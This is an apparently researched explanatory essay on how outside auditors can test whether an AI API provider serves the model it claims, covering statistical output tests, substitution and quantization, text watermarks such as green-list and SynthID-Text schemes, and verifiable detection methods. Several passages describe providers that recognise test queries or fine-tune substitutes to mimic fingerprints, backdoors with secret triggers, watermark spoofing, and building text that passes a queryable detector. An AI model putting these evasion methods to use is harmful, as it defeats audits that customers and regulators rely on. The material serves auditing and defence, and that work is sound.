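# Can watermarks and output tests catch a dishonest AI model provider?

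## Who tests, who is tested, and what the tests assume

Most people and companies that use a large language model do not run it themselves. They send text through an application programming interface (API) to a provider, the company that runs the model on its own machines and returns the answers. An auditor is anyone who tests the provider from outside, such as a customer, a researcher or a regulator. Auditors usually have output-only access, which means they can send inputs and read answers but cannot inspect the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the code or the machines. Several kinds of test are designed for this limited access. Some rely on watermarks, which are statistical signals that a provider puts into generated text with a secret key so that a detector can find them later. In others, the auditor compares the API's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model,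 or asks it chosen questions and scores the replies.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released, and found that 11 of them gave a different distribution of answers. An adversarial provider, one that tries to pass a test it should fail, is harder to catch because it controls both the system under test and nearly all of the evidence about it.

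### One request and what comes back

*Refusals and fallback*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, includes a sample request. A program sends the message "Hello, Claude", requests the model claude-fable-5 by name, and limits the answer to 1,024 tokens. Language models read and write in tokens, each of which is a short word or a piece of a longer one.

The provider's software first routes the request to a group of machines. The auditor can't observe this choice, except perhaps through a longer or shorter wait. Routing mistakes can last for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that, starting in August 2025, sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. The bug affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, and once a customer's message had gone to the wrong server,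 their later messages tended to go there too.

The provider can then place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of the customer's message. The auditor sees only the prompt's effects on the answer, which can mislead. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba a system prompt stating that they were Meta's LLaMA. Asking the models who they were then identified their origin much less reliably.

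Next the provider loads a set of weights. The customer asked for a model by name, but the provider can load any weights under that name. Serving a model other than the claimed one is called substitution. The substitute may be a smaller model, a fine-tuned version of the right one, which somebody has trained further on new examples, or a quantized version. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, say 8 instead of 16. This shrinks a model of 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to 70 and makes it cheaper to run, but slightly changes its answers. The auditor doesn't see the weights or the number of bits used to store them.

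The model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j, where T is a setting called the temperature. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. At ordinary temperatures, an honest model gives different answers to the same question, and each answer is one draw from a distribution that the auditor never sees in full.

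Some APIs reveal part of that distribution by returning log probabilities. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token, so about −0.31 for the first token above at T = 1. It is far more useful to an auditor than the text alone because it shows how close the alternatives came. Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025 and found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, Together.ai returned a value for one, and Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock returned none.

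Safety filters may step in before or during the answer. OpenAI's API documentation includes an explicit error code for customers whose access OpenAI has temporarily revoked over suspicious cybersecurity traffic. In Anthropic's chat app, a less capable model takes over a blocked request and the app labels the answer accordingly, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. In the developer sample, if the customer has opted in, Claude Opus 4.8 answers requests to Fable 5 that a filter declines.

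In that case, the customer's program receives the text, a field naming claude-opus-4-8 as the answering model, a marker at the point of handover, a reason for stopping, and a token count for each attempt. This report is candid, but the provider's own software wrote every field. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 security studies, describes the interface as the customer's only way to see what the provider served and charged.

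### Four claims that need separate evidence

An auditor who wants to "verify the model" may be checking which model answered, whether somebody has altered it, whether it has some stated property (such as treating male and female loan applicants alike), or whether a particular text came from this provider at all. Good evidence for one of these claims can leave the others unresolved.

Cai and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. It scored 78.2%, and a copy quantized to 8 bits scored 77.8%. An auditor checking ability could reasonably pass both, but the scores would barely help an auditor detect that the model had been altered. Watermarks have a similar problem. A provider can put the same watermark on the output of several models, so detecting it is evidence of where the text came from but does little to show which model wrote it.

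Fallback models also make it harder to separate a model's identity from its ability. The newsletter The Batch reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) that Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Claude Fable 5 at 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions when it counted the answers Opus 4.8 gave in Fable's place. The score was 56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. The higher score is fair evidence of what customers get with the fallback switched on, but it is poor evidence about Fable 5 alone.

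Testing for bad behaviour has the same gap. Red-teamers try to provoke a model into harmful or faulty answers, and they may well succeed. But as Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, red-teamers look for known threat patterns, and their results cannot establish that the model behind the API is the version the customer contracted for.

### How a test can be wrong

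Because a model's answers are random draws, a test can accuse an honest provider or miss a dishonest one. Suppose an auditor has a reference model, which is a trusted copy or endpoint of the model the provider claims to serve. When asked to call a coin flip, the reference model answers "heads" 50% of the time, while a cheaper substitute answers "heads" 80% of the time. The auditor decides to accuse the provider if at least 15 of 20 answers are "heads", then asks the API the question 20 times.

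The null hypothesis is the possibility that the auditor tries to rule out, here that the API serves the claimed model. Even if it does, 15 or more heads will turn up by luck in 2.1% of such audits. This is the false positive rate, the probability that the test flags an honest provider. If the provider has swapped in the substitute, 15 or more heads will turn up in 80% of audits. This is the power, the probability that the test detects a real manipulation.

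Lowering the bar to 14 heads raises the power to 91%, but it also raises the false positive rate to 5.8%. Even with the original test, an auditor who checked 50 honest endpoints every month would falsely accuse about one each time. The power also depends on the substitution share s, the fraction of answers that come from the substitute. The original test has 80% power at s = 1. At s = 0.5, the API answers "heads" 65% of the time, and the test's power falls to 25%.

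A test's false positive rate also depends on how the test defines an honest provider. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), on testing services that pass requests along to other companies' models, defines a false positive as the rejection of an endpoint that serves the claimed model "under the reference configuration". The advertised false positive rate therefore doesn't cover a provider that runs the right model with slightly different settings. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, cautions against treating a passed test as a certificate of faithful service, since the test covers only the samples that the auditor collected.

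### Three kinds of provider

The 80% in the coin example holds only if the provider treats the auditor's 20 questions like any other traffic. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) sorts dishonest providers by how they respond to testing. An oblivious provider substitutes a cheaper model without looking at what customers ask. A filtering provider recognises known test questions, such as those a researcher has published, and sends them to the genuine model and the rest to the cheaper one. An emulating provider tries to make the substitute reproduce the claimed model's spread of answers.

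Bruckner argues that emulation is self-defeating, because matching the claimed model on arbitrary prompts amounts to running it, which saves the provider nothing. That seems right, but a provider only needs to match the claimed model on the prompts that auditors send. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work by Zhang, Li and Wang on how fine-tuning can make a weaker model imitate another's fingerprint, a pattern of answers to chosen questions that identifies a model. If the list of questions is short and fixed, emulation may cost the provider little.

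Providers deviate for different reasons, most obviously to save money. Cai and colleagues also mention load balancing, in which a busy provider moves requests to a variant with spare capacity. Jin and colleagues include providers that build in biases or plant a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Such a provider wants to steer users and may spend extra to do it.

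Many deviations are accidents. Besides the routing bug, Anthropic reported a misconfiguration that occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, and a token selection fault that sometimes excluded the most probable token. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and admits that its evaluations missed what customers were noticing. Someone who could see only the outputs might have detected that the answers had changed, but could hardly have told a bug from deliberate cost-cutting. Bruckner accordingly describes the anomalies in his data as statistical deviations and does not allege fraud.

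### Five assumptions

Zhou and colleagues define honest service in a way that makes it easy to see what an auditor must take on trust. For every input x in the customer's workload, they require

D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε.

S(x) is the distribution of answers the service gives to x, and M(x) is the distribution the contracted model would give under the published settings. D is an agreed measure of the distance between them, and ε allows for the small differences that hardware and software produce even when the provider is honest. A second condition requires the bill to match the published price of the tokens the service actually used.

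An auditor can measure S only on their own queries, so they must assume that the same system answers their queries and ordinary users' queries in the same way. This is the same-service assumption. It fails if a provider recognises the auditor and gives them better service. It can also fail when the provider doesn't intend to deceive anyone. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company rerouted some requests for its GPT-5.3-Codex model based on safety checks on whole accounts. At first, notices of the switch appeared only in a test version of one client program. Two auditors with different accounts could therefore have been testing different models.

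Comparing outputs with M(x) requires the trusted-reference assumption, that the auditor has a trustworthy standard for what the claimed model would answer. For a model like Llama, whose weights anyone can download, auditors can run their own copy if they can afford the machines. Gao and colleagues note that most users cannot run the version with 405 billion weights. For a closed model, the usual reference is the vendor's own API. The API is good enough for checking a reseller, but using it to check the vendor is circular.

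Nobody can test every input, so an audit relies on the coverage assumption, which is that the test inputs include some on which the manipulation shows. An auditor who asks only English questions will pass a service that has gone wrong only in German. Crude changes may show even on unrelated inputs. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, they could detect the change in how it continued passages from Wikipedia. A backdoor is much harder to detect, because whoever plants it wants the model to behave normally on everything except the trigger.

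The auditor must also choose ε, the allowed difference between a provider's outputs and the reference. This requires the honest-variation assumption, which is that the auditor knows how much an honest provider's outputs may differ from the reference. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial APIs and to their own copies of two small models. They used greedy decoding, which should have removed chance, but the outputs never matched exactly. An auditor who demanded identical text would have accused every provider in the comparison, while one who set a generous allowance might let a quantized model pass.

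Under the truthful-reporting assumption, the auditor accepts as true whatever the provider reports alongside the text, such as log probabilities, token counts or a watermark detector's verdict. Bruckner found flagship chat endpoints that reported 40 to 60 tokens for a visible one-word answer, without showing what the other tokens were for. The model may have done hidden reasoning before it answered, in which case the count was accurate. The customer cannot check this without evidence from inside the provider's machines, such as attestation, a statement signed by hardware about which program and data it has loaded.

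## What a watermark shows about the model behind a text

A provider can easily falsify the token counts and model names it returns with an answer. A watermark seems harder to fake, because the signal is in the words and a customer can have them checked later. According to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), every provider on the EU market must mark generated text in a form that machines can recognise, now that a transition period under the EU's AI Act has ended (on 2 December 2026). An auditor may be able to use these marks to learn which model wrote an answer, depending on how the serving software makes them.

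### Favouring part of the vocabulary

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that changes only how the software picks each token. Before each pick, the software feeds the preceding token and a secret key into a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any input into a number that looks random. That number seeds a random number generator that splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, with a fraction g of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest. The same key and preceding token always give the same split, so anyone with the key needs only the text to reconstruct it later.

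The simplest version forbids red tokens altogether. This makes detection easy but damages the text, since "Obama" may be red after "Barack". The practical version adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token before the scores are turned into probabilities. If the model gives equal probability to two tokens, one green and one red, a bonus of 2 raises the green token's probability from 0.50 to 0.88. If the model had instead given the red token 0.99 and the green one 0.01, the red token would still have 0.93 after the bonus. The watermark is therefore much stronger in text where the model often has several good options for the next token than in text where it usually has only one.

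The detector recomputes the split at every position and counts the green tokens. Text written without the key should contain them in a proportion close to g. With G green tokens in a text of T tokens (T is a length here, not a temperature), the detector calculates

z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green token count. In a 200-token text with g = 0.25, chance would give about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector counts 90, z is about 6.5. Text written without the key would contain at least that many green tokens less than once in a billion tries. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

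That rate assumes that each token is independent evidence. Repeated phrases break this assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name forty times gains forty green tokens from one random split of the vocabulary. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated sequence only once. In their trial, with half the vocabulary green and a bonus of 2, the detector found the watermark in 98.4% of 200-token passages from OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022. It mostly missed passages with low entropy, where the model's predictions were concentrated on one or a few tokens. In many of these, the model was reproducing a human text from its training data nearly word for word.

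### Marks that leave the probabilities alone

The green-list bonus changes the model's probabilities, which slightly changes what the model writes. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) contrasts it with schemes that leave the probabilities unchanged and carry the signal in the random numbers that decide between tokens. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is the same for the players, but someone who knows the digits can check a record of the moves against them.

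SynthID-Text, a watermark that Google DeepMind published in 2024, chooses each token through a tournament. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and scores each one using the watermark's key and the preceding tokens, usually the last four. It then pairs the candidates and keeps the higher-scoring one from each pair, breaking ties at random, until one is left to become the next token.

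One round shows why this works. Suppose every score is 0 or 1, and the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. Two draws produce one of each 48% of the time and two "overcasts" 36% of the time. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "overcast" wins whenever the two draws differ, so its overall chance rises to 0.84. If the scores are reversed, its chance falls to 0.36, and if they are equal, it stays at 0.60. Averaged over all possible keys, the chance is exactly 0.60, the same as without a watermark. But the winning token has a score of 1 in 62% of cases, compared with 50% in unmarked text, and a detector with the key can add up that surplus over a long passage.

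Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the general formula for the first round. The winner scores 1 with probability

1/2 + (1 − C)/4,

where C is the chance that two draws from the model's prediction give the same token. In the example C is 0.52. When the model is certain of the next token, C is 1 and the surplus disappears.

Real deployments use more rounds. The default is 30, according to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025). *MirrorMark* (2026) describes a tournament in which the number of candidates doubles each round, so 30 rounds would require over a billion candidates for each token. The software can avoid drawing them by calculating how each round changes the probabilities.

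The guarantee covers single answers only. Nemecek and colleagues note that using one fixed key makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike, though implementations can reduce this by varying the seed. This matters when an auditor asks the same question many times. In the earlier coin test, the auditor accuses a provider if at least 15 of 20 answers are "heads". If a one-round tournament used the same scores every time, a quarter of keys would raise an honest model's chance of "heads" from 50% to 75% on all 20 answers. Averaged over all keys, the test's false positive rate would rise from 2.1% to about 16%. An auditor who doesn't know how the provider seeds its watermark may therefore be wrong about how much an honest provider's answers can vary.

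Google has used SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024. It compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers across nearly 20 million live responses and found no difference in user feedback. In August 2026, Anthropic announced its own watermark, which it says is a version of SynthID-Text. OpenAI followed in October with its own scheme, textGrain, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*.

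### From the mark to the model

The argument that such a mark doesn't identify the model has three premises:

1. The serving software adds the mark when it picks a token, after a model has computed the probabilities.
2. To add the mark, the software needs those probabilities, the preceding tokens and the key. It needs nothing else from the model.
3. Any model that writes token by token supplies such probabilities.

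If these are true, whoever holds the key can put the same mark on the output of any such model, so finding the mark doesn't reveal which model produced the text.

Green-list and tournament watermarks are applied after the model has computed its token probabilities, and the watermarking software needs nothing else from the model. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) writes the SynthID-Text tournament as a function of the token probabilities and the keyed scores, and the probabilities can come from any model. Nemecek and colleagues applied the public version of Google's scheme to Google's own Gemma model and to Meta's Llama, and the same detector picked up the mark in prose from both. This argument doesn't cover marks that developers train into a model's weights.

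Detection doesn't involve the model either. Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed their detector to work without the model's weights or API, so that anyone with the key could run it with little compute. A high z-score is grounds for rejecting the hypothesis that the text was "generated with no knowledge of the red list rule". This is good evidence that software with the key helped choose the words, but it doesn't indicate which model supplied the probabilities.

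The watermark's hash works on tokens, and companies use different tokenizers to split text into them, so a detector set up for one vocabulary may miss a mark added under another. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) lists the tokenizer among the things a detector may depend on. A mark could therefore rule out some substitutes from other companies, provided that the auditor knew the detector accepted only one vocabulary. But the substitutes that save money with the least risk are quantized, fine-tuned or smaller versions of the same model, which usually share its vocabulary.

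Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists at least 14 models with text watermarks, from Haiku 5.5, in its smallest line, to Mythos 5.2. A positive result indicates that the text "may have been generated or processed by Claude". If Anthropic served one of these models in place of another, the detector as described would return the same result. Cai and colleagues had already set watermarks aside because they are meant for tracing text to a provider, not for checking a model's identity.

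A provider could make its watermarks more specific by using a separate key for every model, or a multi-bit watermark, which carries a short message such as a model version. Nemecek and colleagues describe both techniques, mostly as ways to trace customers. Such a mark would help an honest provider track its own output and might expose an accidental routing error. It adds little against an adversarial provider, because the provider's software chooses the label. Software that serves a small model under a large model's name can also write the large model's version number into the mark, so the auditor still has to trust what the provider reports.

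### Predictability as a clue to the model

A marked text might still carry some information about the model behind it. The mark's strength depends on how predictable each token is to the model, which varies between models. *BiMark* (2025) makes this dependence explicit for green lists, where the detector's miss rate varies with the model's entropy.

A watermark does carry some information about the model behind a text. Suppose that on a given set of prompts the claimed model has an average C of 0.5 and the substitute, whose predictions are more concentrated, has 0.6. In a one-round tournament, 62.5% of the claimed model's winning tokens would score 1, compared with 60% of the substitute's. If the scores are independent, an auditor could tell the two models apart with about 2,300 tokens, or a dozen 200-token answers, at a 5% false positive rate and 80% power.

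Factors other than the model also change the same number. In the earlier example of two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises C from 0.61 to 0.79, which is more than the difference between the two imagined models. Subject matter also has a large effect. Nemecek and colleagues measured how well the detector separated marked from unmarked text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On prose it scored 0.78 for Gemma and 0.82 for Llama, but on code it scored only 0.55 and 0.57. In 200-token prose passages, it detected 39% of the marked text from each model. Detection rates are a coarse measure, and average scores over many more answers might have separated Gemma from Llama, but the difference between prose and code was much larger than the difference between the models.

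*TextSeal* (2026) reports that SynthID-Text's more elaborate detector, which is trained on examples to recognize marked text, does much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text and has to be retrained for each new setting. A different model is a new setting, which supports the objection. But a different language, subject or method of picking tokens is also a new setting, so an auditor who saw an odd score could not tell which of the four had changed.

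To use the mark's strength as a clue, the auditor would need the detector's raw score rather than a yes or no, the provider's exact watermark settings, and the claimed model's C on the same prompts. Measuring that C requires a trusted reference model, and an auditor who has one can compare its answers with the provider's without using the watermark. An adversarial provider could also adjust the strength of the mark until the score matched what the claimed model would produce. I think the objection is correct that the mark's strength carries information about the model, but that information is of little use in an audit.

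### When the detector finds no mark

Even when an honest provider watermarks its output, a detector will find no watermark in plenty of the text. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector misses about one in five short passages (200 tokens) when OpenAI aims for a 1% false positive rate. Detection is even harder for predictable text such as code. In the trial by Nemecek and colleagues, between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

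Editing quickly weakens a watermark. According to the title of Rijo's article, detection falls to 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. Delbianco and colleagues explain why the drop is steep for schemes like SynthID-Text. With a four-token window, a token's score counts as evidence only if that token and the four before it are unchanged. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the scores survive. The detector can't separate these from the rest, which are now noise, so the text has to be about 18 times as long to give equally strong evidence.

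Providers also leave some of their output unmarked. In early September 2026, Anthropic listed watermark support only for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. By November the list included Opus 5 and many older models, so an unmarked answer from Opus 5 was less surprising in September than in November. Sonnet 4.6 may lose its mark if a customer changes the temperature. When OpenAI launched its watermark in October, it left the mark off by default in the API and limited the ChatGPT rollout to the EU. Providers may also switch the mark off wherever the text is too predictable, and Nemecek and colleagues found no deployment whose provider discloses whether it does this.

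A negative result can also have a dishonest cause. The provider may have served another company's unmarked model or turned off marking for a substitute model, or a reseller may have rewritten the answers. An outsider can't tell these from the innocent causes by testing a single text. On OpenAI's figures, a negative result on a fresh 200-token passage is about five times as likely if the text never had the mark as if it did. If someone has changed a quarter of the words, that ratio falls to about 1.2.

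An auditor who queries the API directly has two advantages over someone who finds a text online. The auditor knows that nobody edited the answer after it arrived, and can ask for long passages of ordinary prose at the default settings. If the detector catches 80% of properly marked answers and the misses are independent, ten misses in a row would happen about once in 10 million audits. After ten misses, the auditor could be confident that the endpoint was not applying the mark the detector looks for, but would not know why.

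An auditor can sometimes detect a watermark without the key. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes tests that send chosen prompts and look for statistical traces of a watermark in the replies. The tests clearly detected SynthID-Text on a copy of Gemma-7B but found no sign of it on the API for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google DeepMind had said it deployed the watermark on Gemini's website and app, so the API result was consistent with its stated policy and was not evidence of a swapped model.

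European law makes some of the innocent explanations less likely, since a provider can no longer choose not to mark its output, but it doesn't rule them out. Delbianco and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires marking only as far as technically feasible, and that the voluntary code of practice asks signatories to watermark free-form text only above 200 tokens. In their simulation, text of about that length could still be too short for a firm result after ordinary editing.

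### What a mark supports, and on whose word

Watermarks are most useful to an auditor when the party under test doesn't hold the key. Zhou and colleagues describe resellers and gateways that claim to pass requests to an upstream provider, but whose customers cannot independently verify this. Suppose a reseller says it relays Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic marks that model's text on its own API and on its cloud partners' platforms, and the reseller has no key to add the mark itself. If Anthropic's detector, which only some organisations can use, consistently finds the mark in the reseller's answers, Claude probably wrote or helped write them. A reseller that ran a cheap open model instead would fail this check.

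The same reseller could pass the check with Haiku 5.5, which also carries a Claude mark, or by having Claude reword another model's content. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chooses every word, and that the mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Passing the check is therefore evidence only that a Claude model processed the text, not that the model the customer paid for wrote it.

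Even that conclusion holds only if nobody else can produce the mark. Phan and colleagues list watermark stealing and spoofing, in which outsiders learn enough about a mark to imitate it, among the known threats. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) proposes using the same green list throughout the text, which helps the mark survive edits, but Nemecek and colleagues note that a fixed list is easier to reverse-engineer. Phan and colleagues also cite research on watermark inheritance, in which a model trained on another model's marked output picks up traces of the mark. A reseller without the key might therefore have an imitation model that shows some of the signal, though detecting it could take many answers.

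False positives matter more when the auditor doesn't know where a text came from. Phan and colleagues imagine a million documents, 0.1% of them watermarked, and a detector with 90% power and a 0.1% false positive rate. The detector would flag about 900 watermarked documents and 999 unwatermarked ones. An auditor testing a reseller can avoid most of this problem by collecting many answers from the same endpoint.

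When an auditor tests a reseller, it relies on the upstream company to keep its watermark key secret, describe its marking policy accurately and report the detector's result truthfully. The evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the reseller's honesty. If the auditor is instead testing the company that owns the key, it has to trust the company it is testing. That company can watermark the output of any model it likes, so a positive result supports its claim to have produced or processed the text but doesn't show which model it used.

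## Who runs the watermark detector

A detector needs the same secret key that the provider used to add a green-list or SynthID-Text watermark. If the provider published the key, anyone could work out which tokens the watermark favours. Forgers could then write text that the detector identifies as watermarked, and people who wanted to hide a text's origin could remove the watermark by replacing favoured tokens.

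Providers therefore keep their keys secret and run the detectors themselves. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's SynthID detector, for example, as a portal where people upload the content they want to check. An outsider has to show Google the text and trust the answer. Phan and colleagues call this private verification and contrast it with public verification, in which third parties can check a watermark without learning the secret key.

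### A disputed message

Suppose a local newspaper obtains a 200-token message that falsely tells residents their tap water is poisoned. The man who posted it says a chatbot wrote it. The chatbot's provider denies this and says its detector found no watermark.

A provider that uses a green-list watermark with half the vocabulary green might report that a text is unmarked. If the provider's usual key gives 150 green tokens out of 200, the report is false, because unmarked text would reach that count less than once in 100 billion tries. The provider may have lied about the count or run the detector with a different key.

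If the usual key gives about 100 green tokens, the report is true, but the chatbot could still have written the message. The provider's software may have left it unmarked or marked it with an undisclosed key. The newspaper can't distinguish these cases from an honest denial.

### Signatures that anyone can check

Public-key watermarks replace the shared secret with a pair of keys. The provider uses a secret key to write a digital signature into the text, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

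*Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a construction of this kind. The software signs a stretch of text it has just written, then hides the signature in the text that follows. To hide each bit, it writes the next few tokens and hashes them to get a single bit. If that bit doesn't match the signature's, the software discards those tokens and tries again. The detector hashes the same groups of tokens to recover the signature, then verifies it.

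The newspaper could run this check without contacting the provider. A valid signature would also be strong evidence for a court, since producing one requires the secret key. But a signature takes up a lot of text. Luan and colleagues tested an existing scheme, PDW, which needs about 1,000 tokens, five times the length of the disputed message. At that length it detected 97.4% of marked texts, but it failed when the researchers replaced 30% of the eligible words with synonyms.

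PDW also slowed the model from 25 to 181 milliseconds per token and cut the share of maths word problems it solved from 81% to 1%. Luan and colleagues ran these tests on a small model, to compare PDW with their own scheme, so a better implementation might do less damage. Any implementation would still have to fit a signature into the text.

Public detection also affects users' privacy, because anyone who sees a text can find out that a chatbot wrote it. Huang and colleagues propose designated detectors instead. The provider chooses who can detect the mark, such as a regulator and a forensic laboratory, and each holds its own secret key. To everyone else, marked text looks the same as unmarked text.

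To protect users further, the scheme ensures that the designated detectors could have produced an equally convincing text themselves, so they can't prove to an outsider that the provider marked a text. In the tap-water dispute, the regulator could learn that the chatbot had written the message, but the newspaper would have to take the regulator's word for it. An optional feature lets the provider prove that a text is its own, which helps a company claiming copyright in a novel but not anyone facing a company that denies authorship.

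### Proving that the provider counted correctly

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) uses one to let a provider show that it ran its detector correctly while keeping the key secret.

The provider first publishes a commitment, which is a hash that fixes the key without revealing it. When someone disputes a text, the provider hashes the key with each token and the one before it, and counts the token as green if the result falls below a set threshold. It then publishes the number of green tokens and a proof that it followed these steps. Anyone can verify the proof in under two seconds and calculate the watermark score from that number. If the true count for the tap-water message is 150, the provider can't prove a count of 100 with the same key.

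The commitment is meant to stop the provider from using a different key to get a lower count. This works only if the proof also shows that the key used in the calculation matches the commitment. In the algorithm that Duan and colleagues print for green-list and SynthID-Text marks, the public inputs include the text, the threshold and the count, but not the commitment. An auditor should make sure that any deployed version checks the key against the commitment.

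Creating the proof takes most of the time. For 200 tokens, it takes about 16 seconds with a green-list mark and 32 seconds with SynthID-Text, which has 30 scores for each token instead of one. For 2,000 tokens, it takes about 30 and 175 seconds, respectively. The time grows more slowly than the text because Duan and colleagues use folding, which combines many identical checks into one. The proof is only about 10 kilobytes. This overhead seems acceptable for an occasional dispute, though probably not for a platform that scans millions of posts.

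PVMark doesn't make watermark detection more accurate. Duan and colleagues report that detection works almost as well as before, so it would still fail on text that is too short or too heavily edited for the ordinary detector. Providers would also have to change how they mark text, because common hash functions such as SHA-256 don't suit these proofs. They couldn't use PVMark to settle disputes over text they had marked the old way.

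### Checking a text that the provider never sees

Both the provider and whoever verifies a PVMark proof need to see the text. This is fine for public text, but a company may want to check confidential reports or code. Luan and colleagues designed VOW for such cases, and it hides the text from the provider and the key from the auditor.

Before watermarking any text, the provider publishes a signed record containing a public key, the tokenizer and the exact statistical test. In VOW, whether a token is green depends on that token and the two before it. The auditor converts each distinct run of three tokens into an element h of a mathematical group, chooses a random number r and sends the provider hʳ. The provider raises this to the power of its secret key k and returns hʳᵏ. The auditor removes r to get hᵏ, then hashes it to learn whether the token is green.

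The provider learns how many runs the auditor checked but not what they were. The auditor learns the colours but not k. With its answers, the provider sends a proof that it used the key in the published record, so false answers would fail the check. The auditor then counts the green tokens. VOW's strictest setting aims for one false positive in 100,000. At that setting, a text with 200 distinct runs needs at least 131 green tokens to count as marked.

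In tests at this setting, VOW detected 93.6% of marked 100-token texts and 99.4% of marked 200-token texts. It flagged six of a million unmarked texts. Checking a 500-token text takes 62 milliseconds of computation, plus the time to exchange data with the provider. Marking increases the model's writing time from 25 to 31 milliseconds per token when it writes one answer at a time, and from 33 to 80 when it writes 32 at once. With marking, the share of maths problems the model solved fell from 81% to 78%.

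The auditor can give the text and a transcript of the exchange to a court, which can repeat the check without the provider's help. This makes VOW attractive for the tap-water dispute, although Luan and colleagues designed it for organisations checking their own files. The provider can still refuse to answer the queries, but the auditor will notice if it gives false answers.

A positive result is less conclusive than the error rates suggest, because someone without the key who can query the detector freely can use its answers to assemble a text that passes. All 1,000 texts that Luan and colleagues made this way passed. They had similar success against two ordinary green-list detectors, assuming that the detectors' answers revealed whether individual tokens were on the green list.

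A provider that runs an ordinary detector could look for suspicious queries, but VOW prevents it from reading them. The provider in the tap-water dispute could therefore claim that someone built the message to frame it, and the watermark alone couldn't refute this. The provider could make that claim less plausible by restricting who may query the detector, but this would also exclude some honest auditors.

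### A third party without the key

All of these methods need the provider to build its watermark in a particular way. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes TTP-Detect, which lets a trusted third party, such as an accredited forensic laboratory, look for existing watermarks. The laboratory needs an API from the provider that can turn the watermark on and off, but it doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

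The laboratory first collects marked and unmarked answers to 6,000 prompts and trains a small model to tell them apart. When it receives a disputed text, it sends the first 50 tokens to the provider as a prompt and requests 16 marked and 16 unmarked continuations. It then measures which group the text resembles more closely, using the small model's internal representations of the texts and the probabilities that another model assigns to their words. The process takes about eight seconds for 300 tokens, including six seconds for the provider's model.

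TTP-Detect's accuracy depends heavily on the watermark. With Llama 3.1 8B and a green-list mark, it caught 98% of marked news-style texts and wrongly flagged 2% of unmarked ones. With SynthID-Text, it caught 86.5% and wrongly flagged 7%. On a different collection of longer texts, it caught 87.5% of texts marked with SynthID-Text but wrongly flagged 21.5% of unmarked ones. SynthID-Text leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average, which gives the laboratory much less to detect.

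On these figures, a positive result is between 4 and 12 times as likely for text with a SynthID-Text mark as for unmarked text. For a 200-token text under VOW, the ratio is about 100,000. The laboratory could set a stricter threshold but would then miss more marked texts. TTP-Detect could help an investigator decide which texts to examine more closely, but it would be weak evidence in a dispute over one message.

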